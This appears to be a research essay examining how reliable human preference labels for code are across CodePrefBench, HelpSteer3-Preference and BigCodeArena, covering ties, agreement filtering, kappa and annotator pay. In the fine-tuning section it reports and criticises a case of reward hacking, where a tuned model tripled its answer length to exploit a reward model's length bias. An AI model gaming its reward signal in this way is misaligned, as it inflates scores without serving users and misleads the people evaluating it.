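Two-thirds of the 18 developers had computer science degrees, and nearly all had programmed for more than two years. Under half rated themselves advanced in Python, and the rest chose the middle level. They were competent generalists, probably not much like the specialists a company would hire to review cryptography. Three developers labelled each pair, with the option of calling it a tie, and the majority vote decided the final label.

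Developers took 7.8 minutes per label on average. Correctness labels averaged 6.8 minutes, with efficiency and security labels averaging about 9 minutes each. One label in a hundred took more than 26 minutes. Each pair got three labels, which took 23.4 minutes of work in total, so the 1,219 pairs with known answers needed about 475 hours, or 26 hours per developer if they shared the work evenly.

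Liu and colleagues estimate the cost at $6.1 per pair, or about $2 per label, using California's minimum wage. This is a lower bound, since hardly any experienced programmers work for that wage. At $60 an hour a pair would cost about $23, and at $100 an hour about $39. Recruiting the annotators, writing their instructions and checking their work would cost extra. The programs were short, self-contained exercises, and comparing two versions of a change to a large project would presumably take longer.

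### Ties and errors

The published scores are 84.9% for correctness, 74.9% for efficiency and 59.7% for security. At first sight, the developers were little better than chance at recognising secure code.

However, a tie counts as half a right answer, which is what guessing would earn on average. On security the vote called 73.9% of the pairs equal. Those ties contribute 37.0 points of the 59.7, so the developers picked the right program in only 22.7% of the pairs. They picked the wrong one in the remaining 3.4%. In whole pairs, that is 47 right, 7 wrong and 153 tied. The same subtraction works for the other two properties:

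| Property | Published score | Right | Tied | Wrong | Right when the vote chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 93% |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 78% |
| Security | 59.7% | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 87% |

The last column changes the picture. When the developers did choose a side, they did better on security than on efficiency. (With only 54 decided security pairs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 76% to 94%, and these were presumably the easier pairs.)

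A team that never called a tie and picked the wrong program in 40.3% of the security pairs would also score 59.7%, but its labels would be much worse for training. The real team supplied 54 usable labels, of which 7 are wrong. The hypothetical team would supply 207, of which about 83 would be wrong. Each wrong label pushes the reward model's scores in the wrong direction, while a tie left out of the dataset doesn't affect them.

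Ties raise the cost of each usable label. At 9 minutes per label, a security pair costs about $7 even at the minimum wage, and only about a quarter of the pairs produced a choice rather than a tie. Each usable security label therefore costs $27, compared with less than $7 for correctness.

Efficiency is therefore the bigger worry for training, because the developers rarely called the efficiency pairs equal and more than a fifth of the choices they made were wrong. Speed can depend on details that are hard to see in the code. In one pair, Python's built-in function for counting characters is faster than a hand-written loop that makes the same single pass over the text, because the built-in function runs as optimised C code. Someone who compares only the number of loops would see no difference, or might prefer the hand-written version, whose workings are visible.

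All of these figures are for the combined vote of three developers. A single developer may well be less accurate. Ignoring ties, if three developers judge independently and each is right 84% of the time, their majority vote is right 93% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, each must be closer to 93% accurate for the majority to reach 93%, and the two extra labels add less accuracy.

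The annotators sometimes made the same mistakes. One task was to count certain lower-case letters, and all three annotators overlooked the word "lower-case". In a security pair, one program ran a system command through `os.popen` and the other through `subprocess.run`. `os.popen` passes its text to a shell, so an attacker who controls part of the text can add their own command, while `subprocess.run` can pass the same text as a harmless argument. All three developers preferred `os.popen`, and hiring three more generalists might not have helped.

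### Confidence

The developers reported very high confidence for 31.8% of correctness labels, 19.2% of security labels and 11.3% of efficiency labels, and high confidence for all the rest.

Liu and colleagues were surprised that developers were more confident about security than about efficiency but scored lower on security. Most of this mismatch comes from counting ties as half a point. When ties are excluded, accuracy is highest for correctness, then security, then efficiency, which is the same order as confidence.

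It is harder to excuse the developers for calling about three-quarters of the security pairs equal and never saying they were unsure. Some of those verdicts may have been defensible, given the weakness of the answer key. But Mistral Large 2, one of the better models of 2024, agreed with the key on 99.5% of the pairs, so the differences were apparently easy to see for anyone who knew which functions are considered unsafe. Many developers probably looked for a security problem, found none and concluded there was none. The confidence scale may also have contributed, since it had no option between "low" and "high".

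A similar mismatch appears when programmers assess their own work. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), participants knew the researchers would check their code for security. None of the implementations was fully secure, yet most participants were confident that theirs was.

A separate "I don't know" button would have shown how many ties came from developers who were unsure. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2018) gave this option to 35 professional developers, who judged 189 machine-generated bug fixes against the fixes the projects had adopted. Each bug fix got five labels. All five matched for 62.4% of the fixes, and leaving out the "I don't know" answers raised this to 82.0%, so those answers accounted for about half of the apparent disagreement.

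### Newer measurements

The model scores in this study are out of date. In 2024 the best model chose the correct program in 68.9% of the correctness pairs, compared with 84.9% for the developers, although the best models already beat the developers on efficiency and security. Developers almost certainly no longer lead on correctness. In November 2026 Farrag had six current models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, judge short programs one at a time. When asked only for a verdict, they accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones, after faulty labels were corrected. The developers in CodePrefBench chose the wrong program in 5.7% of pairs and could not separate another 18.8%. Judging single programs is a different task from comparing two, but the gap in error rates is large.

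There is little sign that people have become better at this. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Language models had written assertions, short logical statements of what must be true of a function's result, for 26 HumanEval functions. Each participant judged ten assertions, in a design that balanced correct and incorrect ones.

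Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. For one function, 92% accepted the correct assertion and only 10% noticed that the other was wrong. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or not, and Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experienced programmers did better. The experiment was designed to test whether explanatory comments help (overall they did not), and the difference between correct and incorrect assertions emerged during the analysis. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but the experiment used dense one-line logic, which may be harder to judge than an ordinary program.

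A tendency to accept whatever is on the screen does less damage when comparing two programs, because it favours both equally. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgements, separates this tendency from the ability to tell right from wrong. Under that model, programmers with these acceptance rates would pick the correct assertion from a pair about 67% of the time. The comparable figure in CodePrefBench is the 84.9%, because it treats ties as coin flips. The tendency does more damage to line labels, because an annotator who tends to accept code will leave wrong lines unmarked.

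### What filtering for agreement removes

The other 145 pairs in CodePrefBench cover general preference, which no check can determine. Liu and colleagues started with 309 tasks, generated eight solutions to each with one model and chose the two whose text differed most. Three developers then said which one they would use, or skipped the pair as a tie. Removing ties and conflicting votes left 145 pairs, 47% of the original 309.

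This kind of filtering is common, and it works well against independent mistakes. Suppose three developers each pick the right answer 80% of the time, independently. They will all agree on 52% of pairs, and their answer will be right on 98% of those, so the filter removes about half of the data and nearly all of these mistakes. It does not remove misunderstandings that the developers share, so it would keep the `os.popen` verdict as a clean label.

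On questions of taste the filter does something less welcome. Let p be the share of developers who prefer program B to program A, and keep only the pairs on which three developers agree (ignoring ties). The chance of three votes for B is p³ and the chance of three for A is (1 − p)³. In the Bradley-Terry model the gap between two scores is the log-odds of the preference, which becomes

$$\log \frac{p^3}{(1-p)^3} = 3 \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

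The filter therefore triples the gap. If 70% of developers prefer B, the gap should be 0.85, but the filtered labels give a gap of 2.54, which corresponds to 93% preferring B. A reward model trained on these labels would score a mild majority preference as if it were nearly unanimous.

The filter also shifts the mix of pairs toward easy cases. Under the same assumptions, a pair that splits developers 95 to 5 survives the filter 86% of the time, while one that splits them evenly survives 25% of the time. The evenly split pairs that survive have unanimous labels only by chance, and nothing in the filtered data distinguishes them from the rest. Agreement within the filtered set is perfect by construction, so it isn't evidence of quality.

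The losses grow with more annotators or a finer scale. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-analysed human ratings of several software texts. Three raters gave identical scores to between 30% and 64% of code summaries, depending on the criterion and the programming language. Six raters scored how well commit messages (programmers' notes on a change) described the change, and they were unanimous on only 8.5% of the messages.

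The discarded conflicts are often informative. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted disagreements in general preference datasets by cause and traced most of them to causes other than simple noise, such as underspecified tasks and differences in response style. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even in the 145 pairs that survived the filter, sometimes both programs had their own advantages and the developers' choice was one of several reasonable ones. Keeping all three votes with each pair would cost nothing extra and would let whoever trains on the data decide how much a two-to-one split should count.

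## A paid workforce with software experience: the code labels in HelpSteer3-Preference

NVIDIA bought a much larger set of labels for training models than the 18 developers in CodePrefBench produced for testing them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents 40,476 comparisons between answers from language models, 8,857 of them about code. The code covers 14 programming languages, of which Python is the most common at 38%.

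A reward model trained on the code labels was worse at recognising correct code than one trained on about half as many labels for science and mathematics questions, even though the people who labelled the code needed work experience in software engineering. The reason isn't certain, but the annotators' instructions probably contributed.

### Hiring and instructions

Wang and colleagues took the coding requests from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by April 2023. For each request, they collected answers from two of 17 other language models. The answers average about 2,100 characters and typically mix code with explanation, so annotators compared whole replies, not just programs.

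Many requests come partway through a conversation. The researchers didn't want ChatGPT's text in the dataset, so they had other models rewrite its earlier answers but left the user's messages unchanged. As a result, a user's message may not fit the answers before it. In one example on NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, the public page for the dataset, the user asks to change a line of code that appears nowhere in the earlier answers. Wang and colleagues checked about a hundred of these conversations by hand and concluded that such problems were rare.

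Scale AI, a company that supplies human labels to AI developers, recruited and managed the annotators. About 25% of those who labelled code lived in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt. The general questions, which required no special background, went mostly to Americans (57%).

Three to five annotators scored each pair of answers independently. Scores of −3, −2 and −1 meant the first answer was much better, better or slightly better, and 3, 2 and 1 meant the same for the second. Annotators could also say that neither answer was valid, but they could not call a tie. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) had used this scale for an earlier NVIDIA dataset to get annotators to look harder at small differences. Annotators in CodePrefBench judged 74% of the security pairs equal by majority vote, so forbidding ties can change the labels a great deal, and some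 of the forced choices will be guesses.

Annotators also had to justify each choice in a sentence or two. They could use a search engine but not a language model, since NVIDIA would otherwise risk paying human rates for a model's judgments. Scale AI took measures to enforce this ban, but Wang and colleagues do not describe them or report how well they worked. The guidelines do not ask annotators to run the code.

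One of the published examples shows that work experience doesn't prevent basic mistakes. A user wanted a JavaScript program that encrypts a sentence in three steps. All three annotators rightly preferred the first answer, because the second skips the last step, though their scores ranged from −1 to −3. The dataset also includes written feedback on each answer. One annotator wrote that the first program failed to reverse the words, reverse the letters or limit the input to 20 words, although it does all three.

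### From five labels to one

Wang and colleagues reduced the labels for each item to a single score in four steps:

1. Remove the item if any annotator said that neither answer was valid.
2. Keep the three labels that agree most with each other and discard the rest.
3. Remove the item if these three still differ by more than 2.
4. Average the three and round to the nearest whole number.

Suppose five annotators give the scores −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2. The three closest scores are 1, 2 and 2. They differ by at most 1, so the item stays in the dataset, and their average of 1.67 rounds to +2, meaning that the second answer is better. The average of all five is 0.4, which would round to 0. Two of the five annotators preferred the first answer, but users of the dataset can't see this because NVIDIA releases at most three labels per item.

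The difference between +2 and 0 matters in training. Wang and colleagues leave out items with a score of 0 and weight the others by strength. If m is the size of the score (1, 2 or 3), the loss for a pair is

$$L = -m \log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

This is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss multiplied by m. The contested pair in the example counts twice as much as a pair that everyone called slightly different, whereas a plain average would have excluded it from training. The filter can also give a result with the opposite sign from the plain average. The scores −3, −3, 1, 1 and 1 average −0.6, but the filter returns +1.

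It also removes all visible disagreement about which answer is better. Three labels that differ by at most 2 can favor different answers only if each is −1 or 1, and then their average rounds to 0. Every pair used for training therefore has three surviving labels that favor the same answer. This resembles Liu and colleagues' practice of keeping only unanimous votes, except that a three-to-two split can now appear unanimous.

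### What a kappa of 0.897 measures

Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.897 for the code labels and attribute the high agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering. They use a weighted version of kappa, which treats a disagreement between −3 and 3 as much worse than one between −1 and 1:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference between labels for the same item}}{\text{average squared difference expected by chance}}$$

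They calculated it after filtering, so it measures agreement among labels that they had selected for agreeing.

This selection greatly raises measured agreement. If three annotators per item never read the answers and picked one of the six scores at random, 28% of items would still pass the filter. The surviving labels for an item would have an average squared difference of 1.47, compared with 8.6 expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.83.

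With five annotators, every item would pass, because at least three of the five scores must fall on the same side of the scale, and scores on the same side never differ by more than 2. Kappa would then be about 0.89, almost exactly the figure reported for code. So we can't tell from the reported kappa whether the annotators were careful.

The annotators surely did much better than random clicking, but the paper gives no raw agreement for any part of the dataset and doesn't report how many code items the filter removed. The best available guide is the earlier dataset, for which Scale AI also supplied the labels. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues measured a raw kappa of 0.489 there. It rose to 0.843 after they kept only the three closest labels and removed 10% of the items, and to 0.878 when they also excluded the items that scored 0.

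Zhang and colleagues had access to the individual labels in that project, including those that the filter discards. They calculated a kappa of 0.389 from the separate helpfulness ratings that annotators gave each answer. Annotators favoured different answers in 24% of the pairs, not counting pairs with only slight preferences.

Neither figure covers code, which the earlier dataset excluded. The annotators' software experience may have raised agreement on the new labels, while longer and harder answers may have lowered it. A raw kappa of around 0.5 seems a reasonable guess for the code labels.

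### Reward models trained with and without the code labels

To find out what each kind of label contributes, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on different parts of the dataset, all starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested the reward models on two benchmarks in which the better answer is the correct one.

*RM-Bench* (2024) has 228 coding items and uses unit tests to determine which answers are correct. Each answer comes in a concise version, a longer version, and a longer version with formatting such as headings and lists. Each coding pair in *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) contains a correct and an incorrect solution to a programming contest problem. Only 42 of the benchmark's 350 pairs are about coding, so each one is worth 2.4 percentage points of the coding score.

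| Labels used for training | RM-Bench code | JudgeBench coding | Right out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 65.5% | 54.8% | 23 |
| STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) | 68.5% | 66.7% | 28 |
| General | 63.1% | 59.5% | 25 |
| General, STEM and code | 69.3% | 66.7% | 28 |
| General, STEM and multilingual (no code) | 68.4% | 71.4% | 30 |
| All four | 66.1% | 71.4% | 30 |

The reward model trained only on code labels got 23 coding pairs right on JudgeBench, where guessing would get 21 on average. The one trained on general, STEM and code labels together got 28, a gap of 12 percentage points but only five pairs. Even if the two models gave the same answers on all the other pairs, a five-to-nothing split would happen by chance about 6% of the time. On RM-Bench the gap is 3.8 percentage points, equivalent to about nine of the 228 items.

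The run without code labels is more informative. Adding code labels to it lowered the RM-Bench code score from 68.4% to 66.1% and left the score on the other benchmark at 71.4%. The drop is small enough to be noise, but neither score improved. The best RM-Bench code score among these runs, 69.3%, came from a mixture that included code labels, but Wang and colleagues report no run on general and STEM labels alone, so we can't tell whether the code labels helped.

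The form of the reward model mattered more than the choice of labels. Wang and colleagues also trained reward models that write a critique before giving a score, starting from a model already trained to reason. With general, STEM and code labels, this version got 36 of the 42 coding pairs right, while the ordinary reward model got 28. When the researchers averaged 32 attempts, it got 37. A version trained on the earlier dataset, which has no coding requests, also got 37. It seems that these models could already judge contest solutions quite well if they reasoned through them first, and didn't need labels about code to do so. Writing critiques takes at least a hundred times as much computation for each judgement.

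### Comments, style and correctness

Wang and colleagues suggest that the weak results of the code-only model come from their instructions to annotators. Besides following the general guidelines, annotators who labelled code had to consider whether it had enough comments and followed established style guides, while the two benchmarks measure only correctness.

RM-Bench provides some support for this. It classes a comparison as easy when the correct answer is also longer or more heavily formatted, and as hard when the incorrect answer is. The code-only model scored 94.0% on easy comparisons, the highest of all the reward models tested, and 52.2% on hard ones. The STEM-only model scored 90.6% and 70.1%. These figures also cover chat, mathematics and safety questions, so they show that the code-only model had a general bias toward longer or more heavily formatted answers, not just toward comments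 in code.

The JudgeBench result is also consistent with this. Tan and colleagues had the same model write both solutions in each pair, partly so that style would not reveal which one was correct. A reward model that relied on style would therefore score close to 50%.

The rules for scoring preference strength probably made matters worse. An annotator could choose "much better" if one answer was entirely correct and the other contained a major mistake, or if the two had major differences in readability and formatting. Both cases are scored 3, so a badly formatted answer could count as heavily in training as a broken program.

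Annotators tended to prefer longer answers to coding requests, even though the guidelines told them to favour the shorter of two answers that seemed tied. The preferred answer was on average 19% longer than the rejected one, compared with 9% for general requests. Of the written reasons for the code labels, 55% used words associated with correctness and 38% used words about length or detail, the largest share for length in any part of the dataset.

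Still, the instruction about comments can't be the whole explanation, since annotators of general questions, who weren't given it, also preferred longer answers. Longer answers may simply have been more complete. If annotators who hadn't run the code missed many bugs, the resulting label noise would also lower the benchmark scores in the same way.

The researchers could have tested these explanations fairly easily by training a reward model only on the correctness ratings, which the guidelines also asked annotators to give each answer on a scale from 1 to 5. If that model had recognised correct code well, the annotators could spot bugs, but the instructions had made correctness count for less in their preferences. If it hadn't, the annotators had probably missed the bugs.

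Other work on reward models also suggests that instructions matter. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that verified labels collected under clear protocols improved reward models on every benchmark tested, although some pairs remained ambiguous even to trained annotators. But if clear instructions told annotators to value the wrong thing, a reward model would presumably learn that preference just as well.

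Wang and colleagues propose combining their code labels with datasets that focus on correctness. That seems sensible, but it needs testing on a benchmark that rewards what the annotators were asked to value. *Themis*, which scores readability and maintainability separately from correctness, would be a better test than either of the two benchmarks they used. At least one later project, *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), uses HelpSteer3 for its general, STEM and multilingual comparisons but not for code. Its code pairs come from a separate dataset of programs with deliberately planted bugs, whose makers removed telltale comments so that style could not reveal the answer.

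### The fine-tuned model

Wang and colleagues then used the reward model trained on general, STEM and code labels to tune Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their algorithm, which is simpler than PPO, generates four answers to each request and compares each answer's score with the average of the other three. They tested the tuned model on WildBench, where a model judge scores answers to 1,024 real user requests. The score for coding and debugging rose from 51.7 to 62.0, higher than the 60.5 scored by GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024.

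It is tempting to credit the engineers' labels for this gain, but two other runs show how much of it was available without them:

| Reward model used for tuning | WildBench coding | Average answer length on WildBench (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.7 | 3,790 |
| Multilingual labels only | 54.7 | 3,607 |
| Earlier NVIDIA reward model | 57.6 | 4,154 |
| General, STEM and code labels | 62.0 | 13,133 |

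The earlier reward model produced more than half of the gain, even though NVIDIA had trained it on its previous dataset, without coding requests. The remaining 4.4 points could come from the code labels or from the general or STEM labels. Each tuning run also used the requests from its own reward model's dataset, so only the last run included the new coding requests. That run also lasted 430 steps, compared with 100 for the run with the earlier reward model.

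The answers also more than tripled in length. Wang and colleagues think the model exploited the reward model's bias toward long answers and went far beyond anything in the labels. This is a clear case of reward hacking, since a preference for answers 9% to 19% longer led to answers 246% longer. Wang and colleagues argue that extra material can be useful because readers can skip what they don't need. That may be true for a beginner, but an engineer who wanted a one-line fix would probably disagree. Model judges often give longer answers higher scores too, so part of the improvement on WildBench may reflect the same bias. A comparison at equal length would have helped, as would a count of how many programs worked.

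### Hiring engineers in 2026

Wang and colleagues write that Scale AI sets pay according to the project, the skills required and the local cost of living, but they give no figures. Advertisements give a better idea of what engineers can earn for such work now.

On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) listed 350 open coding roles, typically at $35 to $140 an hour, with a median of $60. The site earns commission on some referrals, and these advertised rates don't show how many hours people get. Advertised pay also varies widely by platform. In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which compared platforms on roles open to US residents, the highest rate for a typical kind of work was 4.35 times the lowest.

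Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to train AI models, is one of the largest employers of this kind. It advertises a remote contract role, *Software Engineer (Codebase Deep Reasoning & Evaluation)*, at $85 to $125 an hour, for a leading AI laboratory that it does not name. The role is open to applicants in the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, a much narrower pool than the one that labelled code for NVIDIA.

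As well as choosing between two answers, engineers now explore large code repositories, write difficult questions about them and evaluate how AI systems reason about the code. Mercor's *Exceptional Software Engineers (Coding Agent Experience)* describes projects in which engineers grade whether a program handles edge cases and whether a test checks the behaviour it is supposed to, and flag code that would pass a review but fail in production. These instructions focus on faults that ordinary unit tests miss, and they leave annotators less room to reward neat formatting.

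This is gig work. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, about 80% of them in the United States. An AI system interviews applicants, and Mercor's staff then review the interviews. Contractors have no set hours, and projects last weeks or months. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the people who do high-tier AI training work include professionals facing layoffs and full-time employees who do it in their off-hours.

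Projects can also end without warning. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), follows a writer called Katya, a pseudonym. Mercor hired her to help train a model for a company that managers called only "the client". She had to accept a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Managers paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. She did not label code, and engineers may get better terms, but Mercor's software listing also warns that projects start at short notice. Short projects leave little time to train annotators or measure each one's reliability.

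## Volunteers who vote after running the code: BigCodeArena

NVIDIA's guidelines did not ask annotators to run the code they compared. On BigCodeArena, a public website, both programs run before the voter sees them. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin et al., 2025) reports that the site gathered 4,731 usable votes in five months without paying anyone, about half the number of code comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference.

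Most people can judge a game by playing it, but not by reading two hundred lines of its JavaScript. The volunteers' votes seem roughly as reliable as an experienced programmer's. It is less clear whether this is because they could run the code, since Zhuo and colleagues tested the effect of execution only on model judges.

### From a request to a vote

BigCode, an open community of researchers who work on code models, built BigCodeArena on top of Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. A user types a request, and two models answer it. The site extracts the code from each answer, installs the packages it needs and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty or malicious program can do little damage. Each run gets a fresh sandbox with limits on time and memory. If the result is a web page or a game, the user can click and type in it. Otherwise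 the user sees printed output, plots or error messages. Users can also edit the code and run it again.

BigCodeArena shows both answers at the same moment, once both models have finished writing and both programs have run, because users might otherwise favour whichever model responded first. This makes sense if the votes are supposed to be about code, but it also hides a difference in quality, because users can't tell from the wait that one script took ten seconds to run and the other took one. Someone choosing a model to use inside an editor would also care about waiting time.

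Voters choose one of four options: model A is better, model B is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals which models they were only after the vote. "Both bad" is useful because a plain tie could mean two good programs or two broken ones. Zhuo and colleagues nevertheless count it as a tie when they rank the models. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores, so it cannot represent the fact that both programs failed.

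The site draws the two models at random. Each model i has a weight w, and the chance of drawing models i and j together is

$$p(i,j) = \frac{w_i w_j}{\sum_{k<\ell} w_k w_\ell}$$

Ten models with equal weights form 45 pairs, so each pair comes up 2.2% of the time. If an eleventh model joins with a weight of 2, it appears in 31% of comparisons instead of the 18% it would get with equal weight, so it catches up with the others in number of comparisons sooner. The ten models in the study were current in February 2025, and OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini won most often.

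The site also instructed the models to write each program as a single file that would run without further setup. Voters therefore judged small programs written from scratch, and their votes provide little evidence about changes to a large existing project.

### Who voted and which votes survived

The public voters came from more than 500 IP addresses and got free access to the models in return. Zhuo and colleagues also recruited 15 volunteer experts from the BigCode community and gave them detailed guidelines. These experts are presumably the 15 co-authors who are credited with data annotation.

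Thirteen of the 15 volunteers reported experience with Python, but only four with JavaScript or TypeScript and three with HTML. Web design made up 36% of the requests. This lack of experience would be a serious problem if the volunteers had to judge web pages by reading the code, but it matters less when they can use the page.

Voters usually used the programs only briefly. The site recorded clicks and keystrokes in 5,557 sessions, nearly all with web pages and games. Of these sessions, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less, and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. (The developers in CodePrefBench took 7.8 minutes per label, but that included reading the code.) Half a minute is enough to see whether a page looks right and its main button works, but probably not enough to test less obvious cases, such as entering a past date in an event-planning app.

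Only a third of the 14,123 conversations yielded votes in the final dataset. Zhuo and colleagues removed conversations with fewer than two turns and those in which no code ran. Only 10.5% of conversations had a single turn, so about 7,900 others dropped out because no code ran or, presumably, because the user never voted.

This selection probably makes the votes look cleaner than a random sample would, because people who see no clear difference between two programs have little reason to vote. The filter also favours the 15 volunteers, who had to hold conversations of at least two exchanges. Zhuo and colleagues don't report how many of the final votes came from these volunteers.

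Later turns tend to be requests for extra features. In one example, a user asks for an event planner, checks that the form works, then complains that it is "very boring looking" and asks for emojis and brighter colours. A vote at the end of such a conversation depends heavily on appearance. That preference is legitimate, but a reward model trained on many such votes would learn much more about colours than about error handling.

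### Two experts relabel a tenth of the votes

To check the votes, Zhuo and colleagues picked 470 conversations at random and asked two programmers with more than five years of experience to each relabel all of them blind. The programmers had to run every program, use it carefully and decide within ten minutes per conversation.

| Who is compared | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Original voter and first expert | 80.4% | 0.61 |
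| Original voter and second expert | 86.0% | 0.72 |
| First expert and second expert | 83.2% | 0.67 |

The two experts agreed with the voters about as often as they agreed with each other. If the voters had been careless, the experts should have agreed with each other noticeably more often than with the voters.

With three sets of labels it is possible to go further and estimate annotator reliability without any known answers. Suppose each pair has one right answer and people err independently. Two people with reliabilities p₁ and p₂ then agree with probability a = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which rearranges to

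$$2a - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$$

The three agreement rates give three such equations with three unknowns. Solving them gives a reliability of 91% for the original votes and 87% and 94% for the experts. By this estimate, an unpaid vote was about as reliable as an expert's label. However, the assumption that their errors are independent is doubtful. If voters and experts are both misled by an attractive page with a broken search box, the true figures are lower.

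Some of the disagreement arises because people use the programs rather than just read them, and two people using the same program may click on different things. Zhuo and colleagues found that in many disputed cases both programs ran successfully but handled inputs, errors or the flow of the interface differently, so an expert's preference depended on what they happened to try. A short list of things to test would probably remove some of these disagreements, but it would make the voting less natural.

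### The best score a judge could reach

If people disagree about which program is better, no model can predict every vote. A model that made the same choices as one of the experts would score 80% or 86%, but one that predicted what most people would choose could score higher.

Let q be the share of people who would choose the more popular program in a pair. The best possible judge always picks the more popular program and matches a random voter with probability q, while two random people agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². How high the best score can be depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs:

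- If every pair is equally contested, 83.2% agreement means that q is 0.91, and the best judge scores 91%.
- If people are unanimous on two-thirds of the pairs and split evenly on the other third, agreement is also about 83%, but the best judge gets only half of the contested pairs right and scores 83%.

The limit for these votes is therefore between 83% and 91%, give or take about three points because the sample was small. A score of 95% would indicate a problem, such as the model having seen the votes in training.

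The published kappas imply that chance agreement was about 50%, as expected with two equally common answers. If a fifth of the answers had been ties and the rest evenly split, chance agreement would have been about 36%. So ties were apparently rare in the relabelled sample, or the calculation left them out. The benchmark that Zhuo and colleagues built from the votes does include ties, and people may agree less about when to call a tie, so the benchmark's real limit could be lower.

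### Model judges with and without the output

In that benchmark, BigCodeReward, a model judge predicts each of the 4,731 votes as A, B or tie. The judge gets all of the user's requests and the final answer from each side. BigCode's code repository has one mode that gives the judge only the code and another that also includes the execution results and screenshots.

Zhuo and colleagues tested 15 models. Execution results raised the accuracy of 13 of them, and the median change was a gain of 5.3 percentage points. These four show the range:

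| Model judge | Overall | Diagrams | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7 → 66.2 | 56.4 → 76.5 | 52.2 → 63.1 |
| GPT-4o | 54.6 → 63.8 | 55.7 → 69.8 | 43.8 → 57.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7 → 64.1 | 54.4 → 63.1 | 57.3 → 64.2 |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3 → 46.8 | 49.7 → 39.2 | 50.7 → 54.5 |

The gain for diagrams is easy to understand because their code gives little idea of what they look like. In Zhuo and colleagues' figures, the average gain from execution was 2.9 points for games and 6.5 for problem solving, although they write that execution helped more with games.

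InternVL3-78B lost 10.5 points overall, and a smaller model from the same family lost 7.9. Both improved on problem solving, where the output is usually text, but got much worse on games, creative coding and diagrams. This suggests that the models couldn't use the screenshots, not that execution results are inherently unhelpful. In one example in the paper, a grid of lights that plays a sequence, InternVL3-78B agreed with the human voter when it saw only the code but switched to the other program when it also saw the output.

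The comparison is imperfect because the judges' instructions changed along with the evidence. The code-only prompt included an instruction to focus "purely on code quality, structure, and theoretical correctness". The voters had no such restriction, so part of the gain may come from removing that instruction. The effect on diagrams is much too large for this to be the only cause.

The best score, 66.2%, is about 17 points below the lower estimate of the highest possible score. The judges had a harder task than the voters because they were shown the page only as it first loaded, could not click on anything, and were given only the last answer of a conversation that the voter had followed from the beginning.

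### Does running the code help people?

To test whether seeing the output improves votes, researchers could show the same pairs to two groups of voters, hide the output from one group, and have experts check both sets of votes. Zhuo and colleagues report no such test. They illustrate the benefit for people with a gallery website whose two versions look equally reasonable as code but very different on screen. The published votes don't allow the comparison either, because the filter removed every conversation in which no code ran.

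*SCCGBench* (2026), a benchmark of programs that call web services, provides more evidence that people judge code poorly without running it. Two annotators read generated code and judged whether it would run. They matched the automatic check only 55% of the time (kappa 0.05), although they were highly consistent with each other. They tended to trust code that looked right. When they instead checked three specific details, such as whether the program called the right address, their kappa with the automatic check was 0.90. Asking narrower questions can therefore be an alternative to running the code, at least when someone knows in advance what can go wrong.

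Screenshots help only partly. When professional front-end developers compared web applications from screenshots for *WebCoder* (2026), they disagreed mostly about behaviour they could have confirmed only by using the application, such as whether a filter narrows a list correctly.

Running the code can also introduce an error that reading it doesn't, because voters can be swayed by how the output looks. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that human evaluators tend to prefer visually impressive output that doesn't work, and that well-designed scoring criteria reduced this tendency. A voter who spends half a minute on each program will notice its appearance well before a bug in the third menu.

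Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same votes, that judging code is intrinsically difficult even when voters can run it. Lee found that in 41% of the model pairs, neither model won more than 60% of the votes that weren't ties, compared with 17.6% in Chatbot Arena. For the typical close pair, it would take more than a thousand votes to establish reliably which model is better.

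The number of votes needed is a useful warning for anyone ranking models this way, but the conclusion about difficulty doesn't follow. Two models can each win half the time even when every vote is obvious, for example when one is better at games and the other at web pages. Lee also counts 66 model pairs, although ten models can form only 45. He includes pairs with as few as ten votes, while his Chatbot Arena figure covers pairs with at least 200.

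### Newer results

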